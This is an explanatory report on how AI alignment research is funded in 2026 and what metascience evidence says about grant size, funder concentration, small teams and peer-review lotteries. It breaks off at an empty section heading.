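# What the science of science says about decentralized versus coordinated funding for AI alignment research

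## How alignment research is funded and what the choice is

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than today's. The field exists because developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their behavior rule by rule, and training can leave a system with goals its makers did not want. Researchers call such a system misaligned. Some look for training methods that avoid the problem. Others try to read a model's internal computations (interpretability) or build safeguards that would hold even if the model were working against its users (AI control). Much of this work happens inside AI companies. The rest happens in universities and nonprofits, which rely largely on grants, and someone has to decide how to distribute those grants.

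People usually frame the choice as one between decentralized funding, in which many independent funders make small grants, and coordinated funding, in which a few large programs follow a plan. Medicine, physics and defense research have tried versions of both, and metascience, or the science of science, studies how funding and organization affect what researchers produce. Alignment differs from most of what metascientists study in that many of its funders think they are working against a deadline.

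### A deadline nobody can date

A method for keeping a very capable AI system under control is mainly useful if it exists before developers build such a system and give it real power. In most sciences a late result is still worth having, as when a cancer drug arrives ten years late but still saves lives. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now named Coefficient Giving, followed this reasoning when it called for technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and such systems might turn out misaligned, so the foundation thought the time to prepare was now. It has since become more hurried. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work wrote that transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as industrialization did) might arrive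 within the next few years, but acknowledged being unsure and thought most of the foundation's work was worth doing even if the wait turned out to be long.

Forecasters disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a standing panel of AI experts made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed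 down.

Part of that gap comes from definitions. For the panel, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research, and it exists once a company would rather keep its AI researchers and lose all the human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Timing also contributes, because the panel answered half a year before the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. That estimate influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other evidence.

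The forecasts have also shifted. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had implied a probability under 4% that AI would speed up progress that much by November. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2060 in a 2022 survey and by 2047 in a 2023 one, and answers to such surveys also vary with the wording of the question. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had made the largest errors. That is some reason to adjust the panel's dates slightly earlier, though 18 months of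 results is weak evidence about 2050.

A funder therefore faces a deadline after which results no longer help, and no one can give its date except as a range of probabilities. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a two-year grant signed in December 2026 could still be running when the deadline passes. If the panel's median is right, there is time to train a generation of doctoral students first.

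### Award size, deciders and steering

"Decentralized" covers three choices that a funder can make separately: the size of awards, the number of independent deciders, and whether to steer the research. A funder can spend the same budget on many small grants (dispersed funding) or a few large ones (concentrated funding), and which is better depends on how fast output grows as an award grows. Independent deciders are people who can each approve a grant without the others' consent. Having more of them gives unusual ideas, as well as bad ones, more chances of being funded, and makes it less likely that one person's blind spot becomes the whole field's. Steered research follows a plan set by the funder or program, while in unsteered research the researchers choose their own direction.

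BlueDot Impact, an organization that trains people in AI safety, had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by 1 November 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds the field. The grants total $3.5M, or about $3,000 each. This funding looks decentralized if measured by the number of grants, but not if measured by the number of deciders, since one organization made them all.

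Manifund, a small funder, decentralizes its decisions through regranting, which gives individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgment. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1M. Many funders deciding separately can also fund a large award together. On Lightcone Commons, a platform that ran its first round in 2026, each funder picks projects separately, and funders who pick the same project split its cost in proportion to their total giving that round.

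If each choice has only two options, there are eight combinations. AI safety funding in 2026 includes an example, or a near example, of each.

| Awards | Deciders | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Few | Unsteered | BlueDot's rapid grants of up to $20,000, for projects that applicants propose |
| Small | Few | Steered | The Corrigibility Research Fund: one manager, one topic (AI that accepts correction), $132,000 to eight applicants in its first round |
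| Small | Many | Unsteered | Manifund's regranting |
| Small | Many | Steered | Nearest case: a joint call on multi-agent safety from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three other funders, with a lower tier of awards up to $300,000 |
| Large | Few | Unsteered | Coefficient Giving's $70M-plus over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, to scale up its own work |
| Large | Few | Steered | Coefficient's Project Tailwind, which seeks founders for a list of initiatives the foundation wants, with funding that can pass $200M |
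| Large | Many | Unsteered | Lightcone Commons, where several funders back the same project |
| Large | Many | Steered | Nearest case: a $5–20M prize for starting mutual inspections between AI labs, to which Jaan Tallinn commits at least $5M and other funders may add |

The two "nearest cases" both combine many decision-makers with steering. The combination is awkward because a person who can approve a grant without anyone's consent can also approve one that does not fit the plan. Funders who want both tend to agree on the topic first and then share the decisions about which grants to make, so they lose some of their independence.

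Funders steer research to different degrees. In its *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas it wanted to fund, marked its favorites and warned that some others faced a high bar, but applicants still designed the projects. A mission agency such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research funder, steers much more. Its program managers define a technical goal, choose the projects and direct them as they run.

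Independence is also a matter of degree, and the number of people who decide on grants in this field is small by any count. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, though he spent only twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Part-time grantmakers add to that number. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Tallinn has mostly funded, gives around 40 "speculators" roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to grant quickly. At Coefficient Giving, where Hazell had worked, a typical grant now needs approval from one person besides its main investigator.

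But grantmakers also spend much of their time comparing notes, within and across organizations. This surely makes their decisions better informed, and probably more alike. More similar decisions raise the risk of correlated bets, meaning projects that tend to fail together because they rest on the same assumption or because grantmakers used the same judgment to pick them.

### Who pays

The best public tally of the funding is the table in Manifund's bulletin, as of 1 November 2026. The last two columns below show each funder's share of expected 2026 giving and the square of that share.

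| Funder | 2025 ($M) | Expected 2026 ($M) | Share of 2026 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54.0% | 0.2916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13.5% | 0.0182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 10.8% | 0.0117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 5.4% | 0.0029 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 5.4% | 0.0029 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 3.5% | 0.0012 |
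| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2.4% | 0.0006 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 2.2% | 0.0005 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 1.1% | 0.0001 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 0.6% | under 0.0001 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | 0.5% | under 0.0001 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 0.4% | under 0.0001 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | 0.2% | under 0.0001 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 100% | 0.33 |

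Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, accounts for about 72% of the 2025 column and 54% of the 2026 column. Its giving more than doubled, but its share fell because other funders' giving grew faster from a smaller base.

The figure at the foot of the last column is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Writing s₁, s₂ and so on for the shares, it is

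H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. With a single funder H is 1, and with n funders of equal size it is 1/n, so 1/H is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration. For 2026, H is about 0.33, equivalent to roughly three equal funders, though the table has thirteen rows. For 2025, H is 0.54, equivalent to fewer than two. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its H is above 0.18.

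Some of these figures are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation's $250M is Manifund's estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had still not published its list of AI grants. Without the foundation's row, the 2026 index is 0.42. Longview's $200M comes from a hiring page that the organization has since taken down. Some money is also counted twice, for example when Coefficient gives money to BlueDot and BlueDot grants it to others. Manifund does not think this changes the overall picture, and that seems right for the totals.

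Some of the same wealth is also counted under different funders. Moskovitz put $29M into SFF's main 2026 round and was due to put about $5M into the first Lightcone Commons round. Counting those sums under Coefficient brings the index to about 0.35. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, as the OpenAI Foundation's plainly does. If so, a crash in AI company valuations would reduce funding from most of the large funders at once. A boom could add new large funders. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

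The table also includes AI policy, security and training programs, which go beyond alignment research. It leaves out what AI companies spend on their own alignment staff. It also leaves out most in-kind support, such as the $250M of computing power that Nvidia has promised UK safety researchers over five years. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes a smaller offer of this kind, up to $50,000 in credits on the company's model-training service. The AI Safety Fund, an AI industry scheme, is not in the table either. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists its latest awards, which were chosen from over 100 proposals through one review process.

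Award sizes vary even more than budgets do. The mean grant in 2025 was about $1.8M at Coefficient, $390,000 at SFF and $41,000 at Manifund. Coefficient has been moving further toward large awards. Most of its grants above $20M for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and one of them, $160M for the new alignment organization Resolution, exceeds the expected 2026 giving of the seven smallest funders combined.

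Staffing is probably part of the reason. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has about 75 people working on AI safety, which means it expects to give away about $13M per person this year. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that Coefficient largely funds, warns that much of the new money could take years to deploy because there are too few grantmakers. A short-staffed funder that wants to move money quickly has a reason to make larger grants, whether or not they buy more research per dollar.

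### What metascience can measure

Metascientists have several ways to measure whether they do. The most common is to count citations, the later papers that refer to a given paper. Patents, or patents that cite a paper, give a rough sign of practical use. Some researchers score novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of references is. Others check whether a project or organization is still running some years later or has won more funding.

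All of these measures fit alignment badly. Citations take years to accumulate. Alignment researchers publish a good deal on forums and company blogs, which citation databases cover unevenly, and few of them patent anything. Survival is hard to interpret in a field with one dominant funder, because winning further money comes close to meaning that Coefficient Giving liked the work. The case for small independent grants in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) includes $143,000 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution, which then got the $160M. Manifund is open about picking out successes, but the evidence that these regrantors chose well is still that the largest funder later agreed with them.

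Picking out successes is one form of selection bias. Another arises when someone compares researchers who got a grant with researchers who did not. Suppose 100 people apply for 50 grants. Half are strong and will write six papers over the next five years whatever happens; the other half will write two. The reviewers are decent judges and pick 40 of the strong applicants and 10 of the weaker ones. The funded group goes on to average 5.2 papers and the unfunded group 2.8. The grants look as if they nearly doubled output, and by construction they did nothing at all. In general:

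(funded average) − (unfunded average) = (effect of the grant on the funded) + (what the funded would have produced anyway − what the unfunded produced)

The last bracket is the selection bias, and the better a funder is at spotting talent, the larger it gets.

Comparing funded and unfunded scientists can also understate what funding does, because those who miss one grant may get another, as the blogger José Luis Ricón points out in his 2022 Nintil essay *Evidence and the design and reform of scientific institutions*. One way around both problems is to draw lots among good applicants, which makes the two groups alike on average. Another is to compare people just above and just below the funding cutoff, who differ by little more than a point or two of reviewer opinion. Both designs can measure what one more grant does for one more applicant, but they are much weaker at showing what would happen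 if the whole system changed. Ricón notes the same weakness in randomized trials in science generally, where trials are few and small and it is often unclear what outcome they should measure.

Ricón also asked some of the people behind a wave of new science institutions around 2021, one of which he had helped design, whether metascience had shaped their plans. He found that it mostly had not. When they did use it, they used it to support conclusions they already held, and they got their help from talking to scientists. This is one well-placed insider's impression from a few conversations, and he thinks the problem is more the difficulty of metascience than the people who study it.

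No known study of science funding measures whether a field solved its problem in time, which is a further gap in the evidence for alignment. Such a study would need many fields with deadlines, some with dispersed funding and some with concentrated funding, and a record of which fields met their deadlines. Citations and patents are proxies for the amount of good research, but a funding scheme could raise that amount by a third and still deliver the result that mattered a year late. The closest evidence comes from a few wartime and pandemic programs that had deadlines, and nobody can rerun them with the money split differently.

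## Grant size and research output

A funder with $2 million can make one grant or forty. If output grows in proportion to money, both choices produce the same total. If each extra dollar to the same researcher adds less output than the one before, forty grants produce more. If large groups can do things that small ones cannot, one grant produces more. Economists call these cases constant, diminishing and increasing returns. Metascientists have mostly tried to tell them apart by comparing the grants scientists received with what those scientists went on to publish.

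### Two small grants against one large one

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 university researchers who won grants in 2002 from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC): 126 in animal biology, 109 in chemistry, and 139 in ecology and evolution. The grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork. Fortin and Currie counted each researcher's papers over four years, the citations to those papers, the citations to the most-cited paper, and the number of papers that ranked among roughly the top 5% in the discipline by citations.

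They then fitted a curve of the form

I = aF^b

where I is a researcher's impact on one of the four measures, F is the NSERC money, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. The exponent b gives the returns to grant size. Doubling a grant multiplies impact by 2^b, so b = 1 means constant returns and b below 1 means diminishing returns. If a funder splits F equally among n similar researchers, their total impact is

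n × a(F/n)^b = n^(1−b) × aF^b

For papers in animal biology b was 0.40, which implies that two half-size grants yield about 1.5 times as many papers as one full-size grant (2^0.6 ≈ 1.5). These are all twelve estimates of b:

| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40* | 0.84 | 0.39* |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the top paper | 0.57* | 0.79 | 0.58* |
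| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22* | 0.22* | 0.43* |

Asterisks mark the seven estimates significantly below 1. The other five, including all three for total citations, are compatible with constant returns. So the Canadian data don't support concentrating money, but the gain from dispersing it depends a lot on the measure, and in chemistry there might be no gain.

Funding also accounted for only 3% to 28% of the variation among researchers, depending on the measure and discipline. This matters to anyone hoping to fund a breakthrough, because researchers with similar grants can differ widely in output. On the fitted curve, a researcher with twice the average grant should produce a best paper with 58% more citations than that of a researcher with an average grant. But the same money would fund two researchers with average grants, and one of them usually does far better than the other.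 Fortin and Currie calculated that the better-funded researcher's best paper drew 14% fewer citations than the best paper from a random pair with half the money each. The pair also produced 20% more highly cited papers.

Researchers whose grants grew over the following four years did not, on average, publish more. Researchers who also held grants from Canada's health research agency, which were typically much larger, had no more impact than those with only NSERC grants. Below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, output seemed not to vary with funding, although the sample was too small to be sure.

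### The rest of the literature

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed the literature on how funding is distributed among individual researchers and groups. They kept 92 papers from an initial 3,567 records. Of these, 28 were opinion pieces or short commentaries, and only 24 tested whether the amount of funding was associated with better performance.

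Advocates of concentration argue that a group needs a critical mass of people and equipment, that larger awards cost less to administer per dollar, and that money should go to the most talented researchers. Some add that a large, stable budget lets a group take risks and recruit well. The cell biologist Bruce Alberts, however, warned in 1985 that the heads of big laboratories turn into managers who spend nearly all their time on grant writing and administration. Other advocates of dispersal treat each grantee as an experiment and argue that funding more of them gives more chances of a discovery. They also worry about early-career scientists, who cannot match the track records of established ones, and they doubt that reviewers can tell which applicants deserve the large awards. Most of the 92 papers favor dispersal.

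Nineteen of the 24 empirical studies looked at grant size. Aagaard and colleagues group 17 of them as finding a negative association, no effect, or returns that flatten or diminish above some threshold. The other two found that more money went with better results, but neither checked whether the gains tapered off. The 17 studies differ more than this grouping suggests. One study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) compared grants with a median of $1.87 million against grants with a median of $1.03 million and found similar citation impact per million dollars, which indicates constant returns. Another sorted 227 biology projects into nine bands of $400,000 each and found no significant difference in citations between the bands, which would mean the extra money in the higher bands added almost nothing.

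The funding level at which returns diminish varies just as much. At the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences, funding above roughly $250,000 to $300,000 a year per laboratory brought only modest gains, and output fell above about $750,000. At the National Institute of Mental Health, returns on basic research started to diminish at around $4.5 million per grant. A funder in a new field would need its own evidence to choose a threshold.

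Almost all of this evidence is observational, and ten of the 24 studies report only a simple correlation. Half of the studies cover North America, and medicine is the most common field. Nearly all measure only papers, citations or the standing of journals.

### Emerging topics in Japan, and the NIH's sudden wealth

*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) measured research output using the subject keywords that librarians attach to biomedical articles, instead of citations. It classed a keyword as "emerging" in a given year if the keyword's use was rising faster than that of 95% of other keywords, and as "highly successful" if it appeared at least ten times as often a decade later and more than 100 times in all. It then matched 182,810 Japanese life science and medical grants that began between 1991 and 2013 to the articles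 that the lead researchers published before and after.

Researchers with larger grants generally produced more articles with emerging keywords, but small grants produced the most per yen. Total output rose linearly with total spending for grants up to 5 million yen (very roughly $50,000) and fell below that line for larger ones. The number of highly successful keywords per researcher stopped rising at about 50 million yen and then declined. The most efficient grant schemes gave under 5 million yen over three years and did not require an outstanding record.

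Ohniwa and colleagues counted only the lead researchers' articles, and they acknowledge that this could bias the comparison against large grants, which tend to support more people in separate groups. For example, if a 100-million-yen grant paid for three laboratories, the count may omit articles from two of them. This could account for some of the decline among the largest grants, though it seems less likely to matter for grants of 5 or 10 million yen.

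American data show a similar pattern across whole institutions. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) quotes the abstract of a study of institutions that received $3 million to $440 million a year from the NIH in 2006–2015. Output per dollar fell as funding per institution, per award and per investigator rose. Prestigious institutions won awards 50% larger on average, but less prestigious ones produced 65% more publications per dollar.

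*Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) uses Congress's expansion of the NIH budget from $23 billion to $39 billion in constant dollars between 1998 and 2003 as a natural experiment. It compares scientists who won their first R01, the NIH's main research grant, shortly before the expansion (1995–1997) with those who won one toward its end (2001–2003). Each winner was paired with similar scientists who had not yet won an R01, for 14,547 people in total. The later winners gained less from their grants. Over five years, they published 14% fewer papers, drew 16% fewer citations and combined keywords in new ways 9% less often than the earlier pattern predicted. The drop was 1.7 to 3 times larger among the strongest fifth of scientists.

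Lerchenmueller's explanation is that easier money weakened competition, so the best scientists no longer had to take risks to stand out. This result is about a richer system, not award size. First R01s grew by about $40,000 a year, or 16%, but the number of them grew too. When Lerchenmueller adjusted for project budgets, the fall in papers grew from 14% to 20%. If that adjustment works like an ordinary statistical control, larger grants were partly offsetting the decline. The expansion could also have made the comparison group's other NIH funding more generous, which would make an R01 look less valuable even if R01 winners worked exactly as before.

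### Whether the curve is real

The most familiar objection to these studies is that strong researchers attract money. This selection bias, discussed in the previous section, makes large grants look more productive, so removing it would make the returns to size look even smaller.

Selection is a harder problem for dispersal, because spreading money more thinly means funding lower-ranked applicants, who may be much less productive. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) asked professors at about 150 US institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding, and inferred from the answers how productive each expected to be. Even within narrow fields, researchers at the 90th percentile were about 29 times as productive as those at the 10th. In their model, the best reallocation of existing money and duties raised total output by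 up to 160%. Bertolotti and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, since they rest on hypothetical choices and on scientists' beliefs about themselves.

The gain came from moving guaranteed funding to different people, and the best allocation left it about as unequal as before. Rank, publications, past grants and demographic characteristics together did little to predict who had too much or too little. Researchers with more grants and publications were, if anything, slightly overfunded. This evidence suggests that who gets the money matters more than how evenly a funder divides it, and that concentrating funding helps only if the funder can identify the right people by something better than their CVs.

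Citation counts also make large grants look more productive, because well-known scientists are cited partly for being well known. Correcting for this should strengthen the finding of diminishing returns. The Japanese keyword measure does not depend on citations and gives much the same answer. Neither approach captures the value of a single expensive result, such as a genome sequence, that a thousand small papers could not replace. Fortin and Currie did not deny the impact of the Human Genome Project, but their method would miss most of it.

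Overlapping grants are the most serious problem, and Fortin and Currie probably dismissed it too quickly. They argued that money from elsewhere would change their conclusions only if researchers who did well with NSERC did badly with other funders. But other money can flatten the curve even if everyone has the same amount of it. Suppose every researcher writes four papers on a university salary and other grants, plus one more for each $25,000 from the funder under study. Someone with a $25,000 grant writes five papers and someone with $100,000 writes eight, so four times the money goes with only 1.6 times the papers. The fitted b is about 0.34, which looks like steeply diminishing returns even though every $25,000 adds exactly one paper. Four researchers would write 20 papers in total whether one of them received $100,000 or each received $25,000.

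This problem especially affects the Japanese efficiency figures, because they divide everything a researcher published on emerging topics by the size of a single grant. They therefore count work that a salary paid for as the output of a tiny grant. The NIH comparison of institutions has the same weakness if universities fund part of the research themselves.

A shared baseline cannot explain why output per laboratory fell above $750,000 a year, or why Canadian researchers gained nothing measurable when their grants grew, although the Canadian data are noisy and cover only four years, which makes them a weak test. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* addresses selection with an instrumental variable, a source of variation in funding that is unrelated to how good the researcher is. Larger yearly grants raised the quantity and quality of output. But a researcher's total publications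 rose at a decreasing rate with total public grant money, at least for sums under $1 million, and holding other grants reduced the output from any one of them.

That last result is an argument for limiting overlap, and Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* quotes a proposal to do so in the United States. However, according to *Science, interrupted*, funding delays reduce research activity, and having more than one grant lessens this effect.

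### What natural experiments add

Newer studies mostly compare applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff. Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023), in *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, made this comparison using 13,474 applications to Norway's research council. The council is the country's main funder in every field, so rejected applicants had few other sources of funding. Winning a grant added about five articles in the second to fourth years after the application, a period in which rejected applicants published nine on average. Grants open to any topic improved the quality of publications more than other programs did, and researchers with under ten years' experience gained less than more experienced researchers.

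Bajgar and Karapetyan (2025) found a smaller effect in *Research Grants and Independent Scientific Contributions*, about two extra papers over five years, or 17%. The number of papers with the grantee as first or last author, the positions that usually mark the main contributors, rose by 40%. A grant may therefore help a researcher's own program more than the total number of papers suggests.

These studies compare a grant with no grant, so they cannot show whether a grant of twice the size would have done twice as much. They are still useful for the case for dispersal, because applicants near the cutoff are the sort of people who would be funded if the same budget were split into more, smaller awards. In Norway, such applicants made good use of the money. A British result is less encouraging. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* used statistical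 matching to compare winners and losers, and found that early-career awards made no detectable difference to papers or citations but greatly increased the winners' later research income. A large funding record may therefore be partly the result of an early award.

Fortin and Currie ended by asking funders to run competing systems side by side and see which works best. Aagaard and colleagues made a similar request six years later.

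### Small teams and new ideas

Total output is only part of what a funder might want. A field that is short of good ideas may care more about work that changes its direction, and Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, found that such work came disproportionately from small teams. Their paper, which appeared in *Nature* in 2019, covered more than 50 million articles, patents and software projects. It relied on the disruption index:

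D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. A score near 1 means that later researchers treated the paper as a fresh start, and a score near −1 that they treated it as a continuation of earlier work.

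Wu and colleagues found that the disruption scores of papers dropped by 70% as teams grew from one member to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. About two-thirds of the pattern remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist on teams of different sizes and controlled for subject.

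In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie argued that the disruption index (D) itself produced most of the apparent decline in disruptiveness with team size. Larger teams cite more references, and the longer a paper's reference list, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it also cites something on the list, which lowers its score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They then built a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Scores on this index rise from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also separates prize-winning papers from ordinary ones far better than D does.

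Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). Wu was also the lead author of the original paper. They use the example of a Nobel-winning 1995 experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in sodium atoms a few months after another group had done it in rubidium. Its score on the old index is −0.55, which clearly marks it as building on earlier work. Its score on the new index is +0.61, because that index weights obscure references as heavily as the rubidium paper. They also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, those by several authors were still more likely than solo papers to be in the 5% with the lowest D.

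That reply seems right about the flaw in the new index, but it supports only half of the original claim. It shows that larger teams do more of the work that consolidates a field, but not that small teams do more of the work that overturns one. The dispute is still unresolved, so funders should probably not rely on either side.

Two findings from the original paper matter more for alignment and do not depend on which side is right. First, the small-team pattern consistently failed to hold in fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and the journal data are thin. Most alignment research is done in computing. Second, among papers that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suspected that reviewers were cautious or that applicants had committed themselves to a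 plan. If so, smaller grants do not by themselves produce more original work.

### Work that has a minimum cost

All of these curves are averages over many projects, most of them in fields where a small grant can pay for useful work. An ecologist with $30,000, for example, can do a season's fieldwork. But some research produces nothing below a certain budget. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* lists telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers among the resources that science often needs and that are expensive to build.

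A small change to Fortin and Currie's formula shows what this does. Let m be the minimum cost of a project, and suppose that only money above the minimum produces results:

I = a(F − m)^b, for F greater than m

The best grant size is the one that gives the most impact per dollar, which means making (F − m)^b / F as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

F = m / (1 − b)

With b = 0.5, the ideal grant is twice the minimum cost. If the minimum is $20,000, a funder with $2 million should make 50 grants of $40,000. If the minimum is $500,000 because the project needs a large computing budget, the funder should make two grants of $1 million. Returns above the minimum diminish equally fast in both cases. Forty grants of $50,000 would be sensible in the first case but produce nothing in the second.

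Alignment researchers can study the internal computations of a small open model on a modest budget, but training large models to test whether a safety method still works can cost far more. Funders can reduce the minimum grant a project needs by paying for expensive resources separately. Nvidia's promise of computing power to UK researchers does this, as do shared datasets, and a team set up to build a tool for other researchers can too.

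Salaries also set a minimum grant size. The Canadian and Japanese grants did not pay the lead researchers' salaries, because their universities did. An independent alignment researcher has no university salary, so a $20,000 grant that would have paid for a Canadian chemist's supplies might cover a few months of rent and food. The smallest useful grant for people outside universities is therefore likely to be several times larger than these studies suggest, unless they work part-time.

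The evidence also comes mostly from grants far smaller than the largest awards in alignment. Most studies of grant size concern individual investigators and laboratories, with budgets from tens of thousands of dollars to several million. They can inform a choice between giving $800,000 to one established researcher and $200,000 each to four, and they favor the four if the projects are cheap enough and the other three applicants are nearly as good. A $160 million grant to an organization like Resolution pays for many researchers at once, along with their managers and computing. The closest evidence is the NIH comparison of institutions, which doesn't count university money, and Aagaard and colleagues deliberately left the institutional level out of their review.

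## Lotteries and how well reviewers pick projects

Concentrating money helps only if someone can pick the right people to receive it, and Bertolotti and colleagues found that CVs were little help with that. Most funders rely on peer review, in which other scientists read and score the proposals. The funder then pays for proposals from the top of the ranking down until the budget runs out. The score at that point is called the funding line.

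People who favor lotteries mostly accept that reviewers can spot bad proposals but doubt that they can rank the good ones. If reviewers can't, drawing lots among the good proposals would lose little and avoid a lot of argument. The case for a lottery therefore depends on how well review scores predict what projects achieve.

### What review scores predict

The best evidence in reviewers' favor comes from 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each application had a percentile score that ranked it among those the same committee reviewed that year, with lower scores being better. Grants whose scores were one standard deviation worse, about ten points, drew 19% fewer citations. Established scientists tend to get good scores and many citations whatever they propose, so reviewers could simply have been recognizing past success. But among applicants with statistically similar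 publications, past grants and institutions, grants with scores one standard deviation worse still drew 15% fewer citations and led to 7% fewer papers. Reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

Reviewers were slightly better at predicting hits. In the same comparison, a score ten points worse was associated with 16% fewer papers in the year's top 5% by citations and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers reward only safe, competent work, at least among proposals good enough to win funding.

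These percentages come from a model in which each percentile point multiplies expected citations by the same factor:

expected citations = C × e^(−0.0158 × score)

C depends on the applicant and the field. Ten points multiply expected citations by e^(−0.158), or about 0.85. The average grant drew 291 citations, so ten points correspond to a difference of about 43, compared with a standard deviation of 574 across grants. Reviewers had real information about which grants would work out, but other factors mattered much more.

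Other results are less favorable to reviewers. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study by Lauer and colleagues (2015) of 6,873 grants that the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute funded over thirty years. They tested how well percentile scores separated grants that led to a top-10% paper from grants that did not, and got an area under the curve of 0.52. This means a randomly chosen success had a better score than a randomly chosen failure about 52% of the time, compared with 100% for perfect scores and 50% for coin tosses. That result is consistent with the one from 137,215 grants, because an effect this small shows up clearly in a sample that large but is still nearly useless for predicting which of two grants will succeed.

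Both samples leave out rejected proposals, which have no grant to measure. The average percentile in the larger sample was 14, and only about 1% of the grants scored worse than 50, so reviewers had already removed most of what they thought was weak. Scores would probably predict better across all applicants. The studies are therefore a poor test of peer review as a whole, but a reasonable test of the claim behind lotteries, which concerns only the good proposals. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews the wider literature and similarly concludes that panels may be able to tell good proposals from flawed ones but have more trouble ranking the best. It also finds that the best rejected proposals do about as well on citation measures as the accepted ones.

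The US stimulus act of 2009 allowed a more direct comparison of projects above and below the funding cutoff. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute used the extra money to fund 165 R01 grants that it would normally have rejected, alongside 458 that had met the cutoff. Wang reports no detectable difference between the two groups in citation impact per million dollars. However, the grants below the cutoff were smaller and shorter, and if returns diminish with grant size, that alone would have made them look efficient.

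### How much depends on who reviews

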